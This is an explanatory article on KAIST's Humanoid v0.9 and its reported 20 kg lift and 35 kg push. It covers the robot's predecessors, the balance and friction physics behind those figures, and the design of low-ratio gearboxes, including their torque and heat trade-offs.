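# KAIST's Humanoid v0.9: a robot that lifts 20 kg and pushes 35 kg

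## What KAIST showed and how the robot was developed

KAIST Humanoid v0.9 is a prototype two-legged humanoid robot from the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology (KAIST) in Daejeon, South Korea. The laboratory of Hae-Won Park, a professor of mechanical engineering at KAIST, built it. On 19 October 2026, KAIST researchers released a video in which the robot pushes objects of up to 35 kg while walking, and picks up loads of up to 20 kg and walks with them, according to WATTBA's *Mensachtige robot uit Zuid-Korea duwt 35 kilo en tilt 20 kilo* (2026), a Dutch news report published the next day.

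Roboticists call moving on legs while handling an object "loco-manipulation." It is harder than doing either alone because any object the arms push or lift also pushes back on the body, which the legs must keep upright. Many humanoids avoid this difficulty by stopping before they use their arms.

The 20 kg is the robot's payload, the mass it lifts or carries in addition to its own. The robot only pushes the 35 kg, so that figure is not a payload. An actuator is the motor, gearbox and electronics that drive one joint. Torque is the turning force at that joint, measured in newton metres (N·m), and the torque needed increases with the load's weight and its distance from the body. The policy is the trained neural network that turns the robot's sensor readings into joint commands.

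### The video of 19 October 2026

The laboratory titled its video *Whole-Body Locomanipulation with KAIST Humanoid v0.9*. "Whole-body" means that one AI system controls the legs and arms together, instead of two systems that must be coordinated. When the robot lifts a 20 kg load, the single system can shift the hips and feet as part of the same movement. A separate leg controller with no information about the arms could react only after the load had disturbed the robot's balance.

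WATTBA also describes a task in which the robot arranges large blocks to form the letters of the institute's name, adjusting its posture and balance throughout. This tests placement more than strength, because an error of a few centimetres that would not matter when pushing a load across the floor would be visible in a letter. WATTBA does not give the weight of the blocks.

The researchers also state that all the robot's vision comes from cameras on its own body. Robotics laboratories often mount cameras around the room to track the robot and the objects and send their exact positions to the controller. This makes the robot's task much easier, but factories and warehouses do not normally have such systems. Because v0.9 works without one, the demonstration is much more relevant to real work, though it still took place in a laboratory.

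WATTBA describes the method only briefly. The team trained the controller in simulation using reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error that makes higher-scoring behaviour more likely, and added recordings of human movement to make the motion smoother. The laboratory builds its own motors, and the robot's joints give a little when they meet resistance.

### What the two figures leave open

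Both numbers are upper ends, and WATTBA cautions that they apply to these demonstrations and are not an officially measured maximum. The robot may be able to lift more than 20 kg, and it may manage 20 kg in only some of its attempts. WATTBA reports neither a success rate, which would show how reliably the robot lifts 20 kg, nor the number of trials behind the footage.

WATTBA also doesn't give the lift height, carrying distance or carrying time. Picking 20 kg off the floor takes a deep squat with the load out in front of the knees, which lifting it from a waist-high table mostly avoids. Motors heat up under a sustained load, so holding 20 kg for ten minutes is harder than holding it for ten seconds.

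The force needed to push 35 kg depends heavily on the floor and the object. A crate scraping over rubber matting needs many times the force of a cart of the same weight on good wheels, and WATTBA doesn't specify the surface or the kind of object. The picture above its article, which shows a robot leaning into a wooden crate in a bright factory hall, is an illustration, so it can't be used to infer the real setting.

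WATTBA does not give v0.9's height or mass, so readers cannot calculate its payload as a share of body mass, the usual way to compare robots of different sizes. It also does not explain how much a person directed the work. The robot used onboard cameras, not cameras in the room, but nothing in the account rules out a person using a hand controller to choose where the robot walked and which block it took next.

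In 2025 a South Korean alliance of just over a thousand companies, institutes and other organisations set a goal of having a robot by 2028 that can lift at least 20 kg. WATTBA concludes that v0.9 already does so, which is correct as far as the weight is concerned. But an industrial robot would presumably have to make the lift thousands of times without dropping anything, and a laboratory video is weak evidence that v0.9 can do that. WATTBA itself distinguishes between a block task in the laboratory and days of reliable work in a cluttered workshop. It also mentions a contest for this kind of task at a large robotics conference in December 2026, which should allow a fairer comparison between robots than each laboratory's own footage does.

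### Hae-Won Park's laboratory and HUBO

Press reports give two laboratory names for Park's robots. Tech Edition's *South Korean humanoid robot showcases lifelike movement in new test video* credits the previous version, v0.7, to the Dynamic Robot Control and Design Laboratory, and the v0.9 video also came out under that laboratory's name. Inspenet, an industry news site, describes Park as the head of HuboLab, KAIST's centre for humanoid robots.

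Park's team worked on other legged robots before it turned to humanoids. The Korean reporter 정 (2026) writes in *배충식 KAIST 총장, 아이언맨 되다* that the team has studied walking, running, jumping and movement over irregular ground on robots such as the four-legged HOUND. In July 2026 Park joined the scientific advisory board of *Science Robotics*, a journal of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, according to Edaily's *KAIST 박해원 교수, ‘사이언스 로보틱스’ 자문위원 선임* (2026).

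HuboLab shares its name with HUBO, a series of humanoids that KAIST developed with the company Rainbow. One of these robots, DRC-HUBO+, won the 2015 DARPA Robotics Challenge, a disaster-response contest run by the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency. Team KAIST described the robot and its control strategy in the *Journal of Field Robotics* in 2017.

The robots in that contest worked very differently from v0.9. One team used an earlier model, DRC-Hubo, to connect a hose, with well-trained operators controlling the robot remotely through a set of low-level tools. The task was difficult partly because the hose dragged along the floor and pulled hard on the robot just when the final attachment required very accurate positioning. When v0.9 pushes a heavy object, it also faces an outside force that disturbs both the arm and the balance, and its designers use a trained policy to handle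 this.

It is unclear how much of HUBO survives in the newer robots. Inspenet describes the 2025 platform as a new design for which KAIST made all the essential components itself, which suggests that the link to HUBO is mostly KAIST and its experience.

### From a pair of legs to v0.7

KAIST made the current line of robots public in September 2025, starting with a lower body. Asia Business Daily's *KAIST Independently Develops Lower Body Platform for Next-Generation Humanoid Robots* describes it as the base for a future complete humanoid. Inspenet lists its size as 165 cm and 75 kg, and reports that it can move at up to 12 km/h and get over steps up to 30 cm high. That speed is about 3.3 metres per second, a steady run for a person. An ordinary stair is much lower than 30 cm, at 17 or 18 cm.

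The platform's demonstrations focused on agility. Tech360.tv lists a moonwalk, high-speed running and a duck walk, all using a controller the team had trained in a virtual environment. The team was scheduled to present at the Conference on Robot Learning on 29 September and at the IEEE-RAS International Conference on Humanoid Robots on 1 October 2025.

Turning legs into a humanoid took other groups. Asia Business Daily names four partner teams:

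- Jemin Hwangbo's, in KAIST's mechanical engineering department, for the arms
- Sangbae Kim's, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), for the hands
- Hyun Myung's, in KAIST's School of Electrical Engineering, for localisation and navigation, meaning the robot's estimate of where it is and its choice of route
- Jaehwan Lim's, at KAIST's Kim Jaechul Graduate School of AI, for handling objects by vision

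Only the first of these contributions can be traced in v0.9. WATTBA credits Hwangbo's team with the arms and the upper-body motion and does not mention the other three. It is therefore unknown whether v0.9 has the MIT hands. This affects how to interpret the 20 kg figure, because a robot can clamp a box between its forearms or flat palms without any fingers. It is also unknown whether v0.9 uses the navigation work. 정 reports that Myung's team works on recognising unfamiliar spaces with cameras and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light), but nothing in WATTBA's account requires v0.9 to navigate an unfamiliar place.

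In 2025, the partners wanted a robot that could carry heavy objects, operate valves, cranks and door handles, and walk and use its hands at the same time, for example to push a cart or climb a ladder. The v0.9 video shows carrying and pushing. WATTBA's description does not mention valves, cranks, door handles or ladders. These are harder in a different way, because a handle or rung is fixed to the building and the robot's hand has to follow the path the fixture allows.

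Version 0.7 came in between, in March 2026. Its video showed field tests in which the robot walked, jogged, jumped and again moonwalked, according to Tech Edition. Fox News adds that it kicked a football and crossed uneven terrain without relying on cameras, using proprioception, the sensing of its own joints, orientation and motion. Version 0.7 was already trained the way WATTBA describes for v0.9, with reinforcement learning in simulation and human movement data.

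v0.9 is a fairly clear advance on v0.7. In the v0.7 tests, the controller in effect had to manage only the mass of the robot's own body, because a football weighs less than half a kilogram and leaves the foot at once. Proprioception was enough to cross rough ground. A robot that stacks blocks has to locate them first, so it needs cameras, and a 20 kg load in its arms affects the whole robot's balance for as long as it carries the load.

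The published dimensions are harder to reconcile with this account. WATTBA lists v0.7 at 1.65 m and 75 kg, the same figures Inspenet gave for the September 2025 platform. If the robot gained an upper body in those six months, it should also have gained mass. Either the 2025 figures described the complete humanoid the team was planning, or someone reused them for v0.7 without measuring again. It is safest to treat them as approximate design values.

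### Two public statements in October 2026

Two other statements about a KAIST humanoid and its payload appeared within days of the v0.9 video. The first was in a preview of Physical AI KOREA 2026, an event KAIST scheduled for 13 October on its Daejeon campus. ("Physical AI" is the current term for AI that controls machines in the real world.) In the preview, published two days before the event, 정 wrote that Park's team would present a humanoid able to carry 15 kg or more. The team was one of five from KAIST on the programme, alongside groups working on a humanoid aircraft pilot, wearable robots, autonomous navigation and precise motor control.

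In its message for the event, KAIST said it aims to develop technologies that many robots and industries can share, such as actuators and learned movement, more than to perfect any single robot. Its president, Choongsik Bae, argued that success in physical AI does not depend on how closely a robot resembles a person. On that view, v0.9 is partly a test bed, and its motors and training methods may matter more to KAIST than the humanoid itself.

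The second statement came on 20 October, the day after the video's release, when a committee of South Korea's National Assembly held its annual audit at KAIST. Jung-a Hwang, a member of the assembly and a KAIST graduate, brought in a humanoid from Park's laboratory. A ZDNet Korea report, *황정아 의원, 국감장서 KAIST 휴머노이드 소개…문워크 춤도* (박, 2026), gives its height as 180 cm, its mass as 72.5 kg and its lifting capacity as 20 kg. Hwang said its most important feature was its ability to keep its balance when pushed, and she pushed it to demonstrate. A second report, *국감 현장에서 '문워크' 춘 휴머노이드* (정, 2026), describes the push as light. The robot then left the room moonwalking to a Michael Jackson song. Neither report describes it lifting anything, so the 20 kg here is a stated specification, whereas in the video the robot picked up a 20 kg load.

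| Date | Robot | Height and mass | Load | Reported by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| September 2025 | Lower-body platform | 165 cm, 75 kg | None given | Inspenet |
| March 2026 | v0.7 | 165 cm, 75 kg | None given | WATTBA |
| 13 October 2026 (planned) | Humanoid from Park's team, no version given | Not given | Carries 15 kg or more | 정 |
| 19 October 2026 | v0.9 | Not given | Lifts up to 20 kg, pushes up to 35 kg | WATTBA |
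| 20 October 2026 | Humanoid from Park's laboratory, no version given | 180 cm, 72.5 kg | Lifts 20 kg | 박 |

The last two rows may describe the same robot, since both involve the same laboratory and a 20 kg lift, and they are a day apart. The robot at the audit was also 15 cm taller and 2.5 kg lighter than the published figures for v0.7, so it is unlikely to have been that version if both sets of figures are accurate. However, neither 박 nor 정 gives a version number, and a laboratory that revises its design this quickly may well have more than one working robot. The moonwalk does not identify the version, since the 2025 platform and v0.7 both performed it.

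If the robot at the audit was v0.9, then v0.9 lifts about 28% of its own mass. Unless KAIST confirms that it was, the figure can be attributed only to the robot the committee saw.

The 15 kg and 20 kg figures are easier to reconcile, because a robot that walks with 20 kg also meets a claim of "15 kg or more". The team may also have been more cautious about what it promised for a live audience, since it could reshoot a video as many times as it liked.

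## The forces involved in lifting 20 kg and pushing 35 kg

The 20 kg and 35 kg figures are masses, and calculating the forces v0.9 has to resist requires its dimensions. KAIST has not published them, so this section assumes a 72.5 kg robot with its centre of mass 0.9 m above the floor and feet 24 cm long. The 72.5 kg is the mass 박 gives for the humanoid at the National Assembly. The results are rough, but they show which quantities matter.

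### Why a two-legged robot tips

The centre of mass is the point where a body's weight effectively acts. Tedrake (2024), in *Underactuated Robotics*, calculates it for a robot as the average position of its parts, weighted by their masses. When a robot stretches its arms forward, its centre of mass therefore moves forward a little.

A robot standing still stays up as long as its centre of mass is above its support area. On one foot, this area is the sole of that foot. On two feet, it is both soles and the ground between them. If the centre of mass moves past the toes, the robot's weight tips it forward over the front edge of its feet, and it cannot stop the fall by pulling on the floor with its feet. When the centre of mass is above the middle of a 24 cm foot, it can move 12 cm forward or backward before reaching the edge of the support area.

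Acceleration changes this condition. To slow a walking robot down, the floor has to push backwards on its soles, far below the centre of mass, and this push also tips the robot forwards. Standing passengers on a braking bus feel the same effect. Engineers account for it with the zero moment point (ZMP), the point on the ground about which the floor's forces have no tendency to tip the robot. On flat ground, if the centre of mass stays at a constant height and the body's rotation is steady, Tedrake's equation gives

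ZMP = x − (z / g) × a

where x is the horizontal position of the centre of mass, z its height above the ground, a its horizontal acceleration, and g the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 m/s². At zero acceleration the ZMP is directly below the centre of mass, which is the rule for standing still.

*Modeling and Control of Legged Robots* (Wieber, Tedrake and Kuindersma, 2016) shows that the ZMP is the same point as the centre of pressure, the average position of the upward forces under the feet. Because these forces all push upward, their average position cannot lie outside the support area. If a motion would need the ZMP to be further out, the foot rolls onto its edge and the robot starts to fall.

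For the assumed robot, braking at 1 m/s² moves the ZMP 9 cm forward. The toes are 12 cm ahead of the ZMP's starting position, so the robot can brake at up to about 1.3 m/s² without moving its feet. To stop faster, it must step forward.

According to lecture slides from the University of Bonn, the centre of mass may leave the support area during a movement, provided the ZMP stays inside the footprint. The slides also recommend keeping the ZMP away from the edge, where a small error can tip the robot.

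Wieber, Tedrake and Kuindersma describe the motion as intrinsically unstable, because the floor's force always accelerates the centre of mass away from the centre of pressure, and the acceleration increases with the distance between them. With the centre of mass at a height of 0.9 m, an offset of 1 cm grows to about 14 cm in one second if the robot does nothing. A controller therefore has to keep shifting the pressure under the feet, even when the robot seems to be standing still.

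Honda's ASIMO and KAIST's own HUBO walked by planning their movements around the zero moment point (ZMP). A trained policy like v0.9's doesn't need to calculate the ZMP, but the point must still stay within the area spanned by the robot's feet to keep them flat on the ground.

### Lifting 20 kg

A load that a robot holds firmly affects its balance as if it were part of the robot's body. *Humanoid Locomotion and Manipulation*, a survey by Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), describes a controller that adds the payload to a simplified model that represents the robot as a single rigid body.

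Suppose the robot holds the 20 kg load 0.35 m in front of its own centre of mass, at the same height. The two together weigh 92.5 kg, and their combined centre of mass is further forward by

20 × 0.35 / 92.5 = 0.076 m, or 7.6 cm.

This uses up nearly two-thirds of the 12 cm in front. The robot can still stand, but its maximum deceleration on the same footprint falls from 1.3 to about 0.5 m/s². A robot that can hold 20 kg while standing may fall over when it stops walking, so v0.9's ability to walk with the load is better evidence of balance than the lift alone.

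The shoulders must also supply torque to support the load. If they are directly above the robot's centre of mass, the load is 0.35 m in front of them too. Its weight is 196 N, so holding it still takes about 69 N·m from the two shoulders together, or 34 N·m each. Two 4 kg arms, each with its centre of mass 0.2 m in front of the shoulder, would add about 16 N·m to the total. Accelerating the load upwards at 2 m/s² would raise the 69 N·m to 83 N·m.

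The distance to the load affects both balance and shoulders in direct proportion:

| Distance of the 20 kg load in front of the robot's centre of mass | Forward shift of the combined centre | Torque from the load, both shoulders together |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25 m | 5.4 cm | 49 N·m |
| 0.35 m | 7.6 cm | 69 N·m |
| 0.50 m | 10.8 cm | 98 N·m |

At half a metre, the combined centre is only about 1 cm behind the toes.

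The simplest correction is to tilt the whole body back about 5 degrees from the ankles, which puts the combined centre of mass over the middle of the feet again. This barely reduces the torque on the shoulders, because they move back with the load and the distance between them hardly changes.

Holding the load closer helps with both, but the object's size limits how close it can be. A box 40 cm deep has its centre 20 cm from the robot's chest even when the robot presses it flat against its body. A robot can also support the load with more than its arms. The Asia Business Daily's *Boston Dynamics Unveils Humanoid Robot Video* describes the Atlas humanoid lifting a small refrigerator of up to 23 kg with its knees and both arms. A knee under the load can presumably take some of the weight while the arms get a better hold.

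Picking the load up from the floor shifts the effort to the hips and knees. If the robot stoops with its torso tilted 45 degrees and its arms hanging straight down, the load is directly below the shoulders, which need almost no torque to hold it. Assuming the body above the hips weighs 40 kg, with its centre of mass 0.30 m from the hips, and the shoulders are 0.45 m from the hips, the hips must supply about 83 N·m for the body and 62 N·m for the load, or roughly 73 N·m per hip.

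Squatting keeps the torso more upright, which reduces the load on the hips but increases it on the knees. When the legs are straight, the weight passes almost through the knee joints, so they need little torque. In a deep squat, the knees may be 20 cm in front of the combined centre of mass. If 62 kg of the robot is above the knees, each knee must supply about 80 N·m with the 20 kg load and 61 N·m without it, so most of the effort goes into lifting the robot itself.

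A squat also makes balance harder if the box is too wide to fit between the legs, because the robot then has to hold it in front of its knees. That can easily put the box at the half-metre distance in the table's last row.

### Pushing 35 kg

When a robot pushes an object across the floor, the floor carries the object's weight. The robot only has to overcome friction. The friction coefficient is the ratio between the friction force and the force pressing the two surfaces together, and 0.4 is a reasonable value for a wooden crate on a hard floor. Sliding 35 kg then takes

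0.4 × 35 × 9.81 = 137 N,

which is less than the 196 N weight of the 20 kg load. The larger of the two headline masses may well involve the smaller force.

The crate pushes back on the hands with the same 137 N. At a height of 1 m, this produces a moment of 137 N·m that tips the robot backwards. The robot can balance this moment only with its own weight of 711 N, by keeping its centre of mass 137 N·m / 711 N = 0.19 m ahead of the centre of pressure under its feet.

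Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PushMimic*, derive the same balance for a robot pushing a box up a ramp. In their model the push force is

F = m × g × (sin α + μ × cos α)

where m is the mass of the box, α the angle of the ramp and μ the friction coefficient. On level ground, their equation for the robot's lean reduces to

forward shift = (m / M) × h × μ

where M is the robot's mass and h the height of its hands. A heavier robot needs to lean less, and lower hands help too: at 0.7 m the shift falls from 19 cm to about 14 cm.

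Pushing lower also makes the crate less likely to tip. With a push at a height of 1 m and a friction coefficient of 0.4, an evenly loaded crate less than 80 cm from front to back would topple forwards before it slid. If v0.9 pushed a shallower crate than that across such a floor, its hands must have been lower than 1 m.

A shift of 19 cm puts the robot's centre of mass 7 cm in front of its toes if the pressure is under the middle of its feet. The robot is then leaning on the crate, and if the resistance disappears, it has to step or fall. The resistance drops by a smaller amount at the start of most pushes, because an object usually takes more force to get moving than to keep moving. If the friction coefficient drops from 0.5 to 0.4 when the crate breaks free, the shift the robot needs drops from 24 cm to 19 cm almost at once. The robot can compensate for the 5 cm difference by moving the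 pressure towards its toes, if the controller reacts in time.

Zhuang and colleagues measured how posture changes with load on a G1, a small humanoid made by the Chinese company Unitree. The robot pushed a box up a treadmill inclined at 10 degrees while people added weights to the box. The robot's torso tilted forward by 46.8 degrees when the box weighed 10 kg, 48.4 degrees at 15 kg and 52.8 degrees at 19 kg. With the box at 10 kg, raising the treadmill from level to 12.6 degrees increased the tilt from 39.1 to 48.3 degrees. These angles are much larger than the lean of the centre of mass, because the torso can tilt a long way while the hips and legs stay behind it. The measurements therefore support the trend the formula predicts more than its exact values, and the team uses the model only for intuition.

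A cart with a total mass of 35 kg and a rolling resistance coefficient of 0.02 takes about 7 N to keep moving, one-twentieth of the force for the crate, and the robot's centre of mass needs to shift by only 1 cm. Accelerating the cart at 1 m/s² takes another 35 N, and a 5-degree ramp adds about 30 N. With both, the total is about half the force the crate needs on level ground.

This is why robots can move such large masses on wheels. VnExpress' *China’s 35-kg humanoid robot pulls 1.4-ton car* reports on a G1 that pulled the car in a car park. Car tyres on hard paving have a rolling coefficient of around 0.01, so keeping the car moving would take roughly 137 N. This is the same force as sliding the 35 kg crate, because the car is 40 times as heavy but has a coefficient one-fortieth as large.

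The force v0.9 needed to push the 35 kg object could have been anywhere from 7 N, which a small child could manage, to well over 137 N, depending on the object and the floor.

The two headline masses also measure different abilities, so neither can be calculated from the other. Lifting requires the joints to hold up a weight for as long as the task lasts, while pushing requires the robot to brace against a horizontal force without tipping or slipping. Controllers often represent the two differently as well. Gu and colleagues describe methods that add an outside force to the robot's equations of motion without treating the object as part of the body.

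### Foot slip

A balanced robot can still fail to move a crate if its feet slide backwards. The floor has to push the soles forwards with the same 137 N that the hands apply to the crate. Wieber, Tedrake and Kuindersma use the standard Coulomb model, in which a foot doesn't slip as long as the horizontal force on it is no more than the friction coefficient times the vertical force. With 711 N pressing down, the soles need a coefficient of at least 137 / 711, or 0.19.

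Clean rubber on dry concrete provides several times that, but a wet or dusty floor may not. The margin also shrinks when the robot speeds up. Accelerating the robot and crate together at 1 m/s² takes about 108 N more, which raises the required coefficient of friction to 0.34.

Pushing depends on the robot's mass as much as its strength. A 35 kg robot pushing the same crate would need soles that grip the floor better than the crate does, no matter how powerful its motors were. Carrying a load doesn't create this problem, because the extra weight presses the soles harder against the floor.

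Pushing slightly upwards makes the feet less likely to slip. If the hands also lift with 50 N, the crate presses less on the floor, so the force needed to slide it falls to 117 N, and the feet press harder. The soles then need a friction coefficient of only 0.15. However, the palms can slip if their coefficient against the crate is below about 0.43.

### Choosing a pushing posture by calculation

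Choosing a good posture manually is difficult because the hands, feet and crate can all slip or tip. Li and Nguyen (2023), in *Kinodynamics-based Pose Optimization for Humanoid Loco-manipulation*, use a program to search for one before the push starts. Its inputs are the object's position, size and mass, the friction coefficients at the floor, hands and feet, and the robot's normal standing position. It returns the joint angles and body tilt of a single posture for the whole push, and the force the hands should apply.

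Many postures could move a given box. The program looks for the one that keeps the centre of mass close to its standing height, turns the body as little as possible (above all sideways) and needs the smallest forces at the hands and feet. It rejects any posture that breaks one of these conditions:

- The forces and moments on both the robot and the object must balance during a steady push.
- Every joint must stay within its range.
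- The hands must touch the side of the object facing the robot, and the shoulders must stay behind the hands.
- The feet must be on the ground and no further forward than the hips.
- Neither the hands nor the feet may need more friction than their surfaces provide.

Including the object's own balance helps the program avoid pushes that would topple the box. Li and Nguyen also use the friction of a box that is already sliding, which is lower than the friction at the start. This lowers the target force, so the first push is less likely to tip the box over.

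The search took 250 ms on average over 50 randomly chosen set-ups, which is fast enough to pick a posture before a push but too slow to keep the robot balanced during one. A second program therefore handles the push. It uses model predictive control, repeatedly planning the forces at the hands and feet a short time ahead and correcting the plan as the robot moves.

Li and Nguyen tested whether a simulated robot needed both the chosen posture and a controller that accounted for the box when pushing a 10 kg box with a friction coefficient of 0.5. An ordinary walking controller that ignored the box performed poorly. Adding the chosen posture made the speed steadier, but the hands eventually slipped off the box. A controller that accounted for the box could not correct its turning effectively without the chosen posture. Only the combination kept the box straight and at the right speed.

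The same combination let a simulated 17 kg robot push a 20 kg box, 118% of its own mass, at 0.3 m/s without exceeding its motors' torque limits. By comparison, 35 kg is 48% of the mass of a 72.5 kg robot. The simulated result is less impressive than these percentages suggest, because Li and Nguyen assumed that the box's mass, friction and exact position were known, and they did not try the method on a physical robot.

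## Motors and gearboxes for heavy loads

In the estimates above, each knee of a 72.5 kg robot needs about 80 N·m of torque in a deep squat with a 20 kg load. A motor small enough to fit in a knee can't supply that directly, so it drives the joint through a gearbox. More gearing makes a load easier to hold, but it also makes the joint slower and harder for outside forces to move.

### From current to joint torque

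A motor's torque is roughly proportional to the current in its windings. The torque constant k gives the torque per ampere. The gearbox then reduces the speed and multiplies the torque by the gear ratio N, the number of motor turns per turn of the joint:

joint torque = η × N × k × I

where I is the current and η the gearbox's efficiency, the share of the power that gets through.

KAIST has not published the motor torque constant or gear ratio for v0.9, but it has for a one-legged hopping robot that Park's team built as a step towards its humanoid. *Design of a 3-DOF Hopping Robot with an Optimized Gearbox* (Choe, Kim and colleagues, 2025) lists a torque constant of 0.32 N·m per ampere and a 20:1 gearbox for the robot's knee. Before losses, the motor produces 16 N·m at 50 A, which the gearbox raises to 320 N·m at the joint. Holding 80 N·m at the joint takes 12.5 A.

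The losses are large enough to matter. *RAIPAL* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot arm from Jemin Hwangbo's laboratory at KAIST that has the same type of gearbox at 22:1. Its measured efficiency was 88 to 93% when the motor drove the joint, and about 84% on average when an outside force drove the motor. With similar losses, the hopping robot's 320 N·m would be closer to 290 N·m.

### What a high ratio costs

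A 100:1 gearbox would cut the knee's current to a fifth. Designers of legged robots long had to use high ratios, according to the review *Advances, challenges, and opportunities for legged robots* (Frey, Mattamala and colleagues, 2026), which Park co-authored. Their motors were built to spin fast and produced too little torque for a leg without a large gear reduction.

High ratios add friction, and they also make the motor's own inertia feel much larger at the joint. When the joint accelerates, the motor's spinning part (the rotor) has to accelerate N times as fast, which takes N times the torque. The gearbox multiplies that torque by N again on its way to the joint. Engineers call the result reflected inertia:

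reflected inertia = N² × rotor inertia

Cutting N from 100 to 10 therefore reduces it a hundredfold, if the motor stays the same.

The hopping robot's knee rotor has an inertia of 0.00092 kg·m², which a 20:1 gearbox raises to an effective 0.37 kg·m² at the knee. The robot's calf and foot have about the same inertia around the knee, roughly 0.4 kg·m² if the calf is a uniform rod. With a 100:1 gearbox, the rotor would contribute 9.2 kg·m², more than 20 times as much as the calf and foot.

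This matters most when something hits the robot, such as when a foot lands hard or a hand runs into a crate, because the shock has to spin up the rotor through the gear teeth. Park told Popular Science that a hammer blow to a linkage on a highly geared joint could shatter the teeth. Friction also makes outside forces harder to detect from the motor current. In a joint with little friction, the current is a good measure of the torque, so Frey and colleagues note that the robot needs no separate torque sensor.

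High gear ratios have advantages for heavy work. *AthenaZero* (Morgan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports that many commercial robot arms use 80:1 or more because this improves positioning and reduces the power needed to hold still.

### Quasi-direct drive

A direct-drive motor turns the joint without a gearbox. Quasi-direct drive uses a low-ratio gearbox and makes up for the lost torque with a stronger motor. The motor is typically wide and flat, because the same magnetic force produces more torque at a larger radius.

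The approach comes from MIT, where Sangbae Kim and colleagues used it in the Cheetah series of four-legged robots. Park also worked on it there and co-authored a 2017 paper on high-speed running with Cheetah 2.

Park told Popular Science that his team cut the gear ratio to about a tenth of conventional levels and strengthened the motor, mainly to help with training. Most simulators model joint friction poorly, so a policy that had learned to walk in simulation lost its balance on the real robot's stiff joints. Reducing the friction made the real robot behave more like the simulated one.

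The hopping robot's ankle motors have a gear ratio of 8:1, a tenth of the 80:1 in Morgan and colleagues' comparison, but its knee has a ratio of 20:1, a quarter of the 80:1. Choe and colleagues explain that a humanoid-scale joint needs more torque than a low ratio can provide in the available space. James-Rodil (2026), in *Humanoid robot shows speed and real skill*, reports that v0.7 also uses quasi-direct drive, but gives no ratios.

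The hundredfold reduction in inertia is also too optimistic if the motor changes. Morgan and colleagues point out that, under idealised scaling, the reflected inertia stays the same for a given joint torque and motor mass. Doubling the rotor's radius doubles the torque, so N can be halved, but it also quadruples the rotor's inertia, which cancels the reduction from the smaller N². In practice a low ratio still helps, because gears add mass and friction.

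Gears with a low ratio can still break. In *Learning Impact-Rich Rotational Maneuvers via Centroidal Velocity Rewards and Sim-to-Real Techniques* (Kang, Kim and colleagues, 2025), the hopping robot did front flips, and the landing on the second attempt fractured a gear in its 8:1 ankle. The robot survived eight flips after the team trained it to land on one corner of the foot and roll, which spread the impact over a longer time.

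### The 320 N·m knee

The 320 N·m knee torque reported for v0.7 is the same as the figure Choe and colleagues published for the hopping robot in May 2025, ten months before v0.7 appeared. It is exactly 20 × 0.32 × 50, so it looks like a value calculated without deducting losses.

v0.7 may well use the same knee actuator. Choe and colleagues call the hopping robot an intermediate prototype for a two-legged robot with six joints per leg and one at the waist, based on the same gearbox design method. But they do not give that robot's joint torques, and the website of Park's laboratory, KAIST DRCD Lab, says only that the humanoid has a "fully custom actuator system". The 320 N·m is best treated as a primary figure for the hopping robot and a plausible one for v0.7. For v0.9 there is no published joint torque.

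The paper also suggests that v0.7's puzzling dimensions, 165 cm and 75 kg, come from the body data of an adult man, which the team used as a design reference.

### The gearbox inside the knee

The team presented the hopping robot at the 2025 IEEE-RAS humanoids conference. Its knee needed a fairly high gear ratio, a flat shape and a central hole for cables. The team chose a 3K compound planetary gearbox, which provides a large reduction with one compact set of gears.

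The motor turns a central "sun" gear with 44 teeth. Around it, planet gears roll along the inside of a fixed ring with 132 teeth. Each planet has two sets of teeth on one body. One set of 44 meshes with the sun and the fixed ring, and the other set of 32 drives a second ring with 120 teeth, which is connected to the joint. Four turns of the motor carry the planets once around the sun. Meanwhile, the second ring advances only a fifth of a turn, because the two sets of teeth nearly cancel each other's motion. The joint therefore turns once for every 4 × 5 = 20 turns of the motor.

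Finding good tooth counts by hand is slow, since they must be whole numbers and the ratio depends on them in a nonlinear way. Choe and colleagues used mixed-integer nonlinear programming, an optimisation method for such problems. The program looked for a large sun gear, to leave room for the cable hole, and for small planets and a small output ring, to save mass. It also had to satisfy these conditions:

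- The ratio is 20:1.
- The gears mesh, and the planets can be assembled at equal spacing.
- The planets leave enough room for the frame that holds them.
- The fixed ring fits the space inside the rotor.

The fixed ring nearly fills the space inside the rotor, with a nominal diameter of 79.2 mm compared with the rotor's inner diameter of 79.4 mm. Putting the gears inside the motor keeps the actuator's thickness to 47 mm. The actuator has a mass of 2.27 kg and a 12 mm hole for cables.

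The published objective and conditions do not include heat, which is a significant omission for a robot that carries loads. KAIST DRCD Lab's *KAIST HOUND 1* does list motor thermal limits among the constraints on the gear design of the team's earlier four-legged robot, HOUND.

### Heat while holding a load

A motor holding a load in place does no mechanical work, so all the electrical power it draws turns into heat. The heat in the windings equals the square of the current times their resistance. At a fixed joint torque, halving the gear ratio N doubles the current and quadruples the heat in the same motor.

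The main objection to quasi-direct drive for heavy work is the heat from holding a load. Lowering the gear ratio from 100:1 to 10:1 reduces the reflected inertia a hundredfold but increases this heat a hundredfold. Morgan and colleagues accept the extra heat in AthenaZero, a two-armed robot for throwing and catching, which they designed to hold loads for minutes instead of indefinitely.

Because a motor's heat rises with the square of its torque, a payload increases the heat by a larger percentage than the torque. In the deep squat from the previous section, the 20 kg load raises the torque at each knee by 31%, from 61 to 80 N·m, and the heat by 72%.

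Overheating limits legged robots even with much lighter loads. In *From Temperature-Limited to Battery-Limited Legged Locomotion*, Ségas, Opra and colleagues (2026) put 5 kg on a Unitree Go2, a small four-legged robot, and had it walk at 1 m/s. With an ordinary learned policy, the robot shut down after 19 minutes, long before the battery was empty. A robot stops when its hottest motor reaches the temperature limit, even if the other motors are cool.

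A two-legged robot also falls when its motors shut down. In *Autonomous Track Racing with a Commercially Available Humanoid* (2026), the motors cut out after about 50 m of running and the robot fell. The limiting factor was the temperature of the transistors that switch the motor's current, so cooling the windings alone may not be enough. If v0.9 overheated while carrying 20 kg, it would presumably fall and drop the load.

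### Peak and continuous torque

Motors take time to heat up, so an actuator can briefly deliver much more torque than it can sustain. Its peak torque is the most it can produce for a short time, and its continuous torque is the most it can hold for a long time without exceeding its temperature limit.

Kim and colleagues report that the upper-arm actuators in their robot arm deliver 180 N·m for 26 seconds but only 56 N·m for 30 minutes. The arm moved a 20 kg load for 60 seconds and a 5 kg load for 25 minutes.

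They model the temperature T of each actuator after a time t as

T = T₀ + P × R × (1 − e^(−t/RC))

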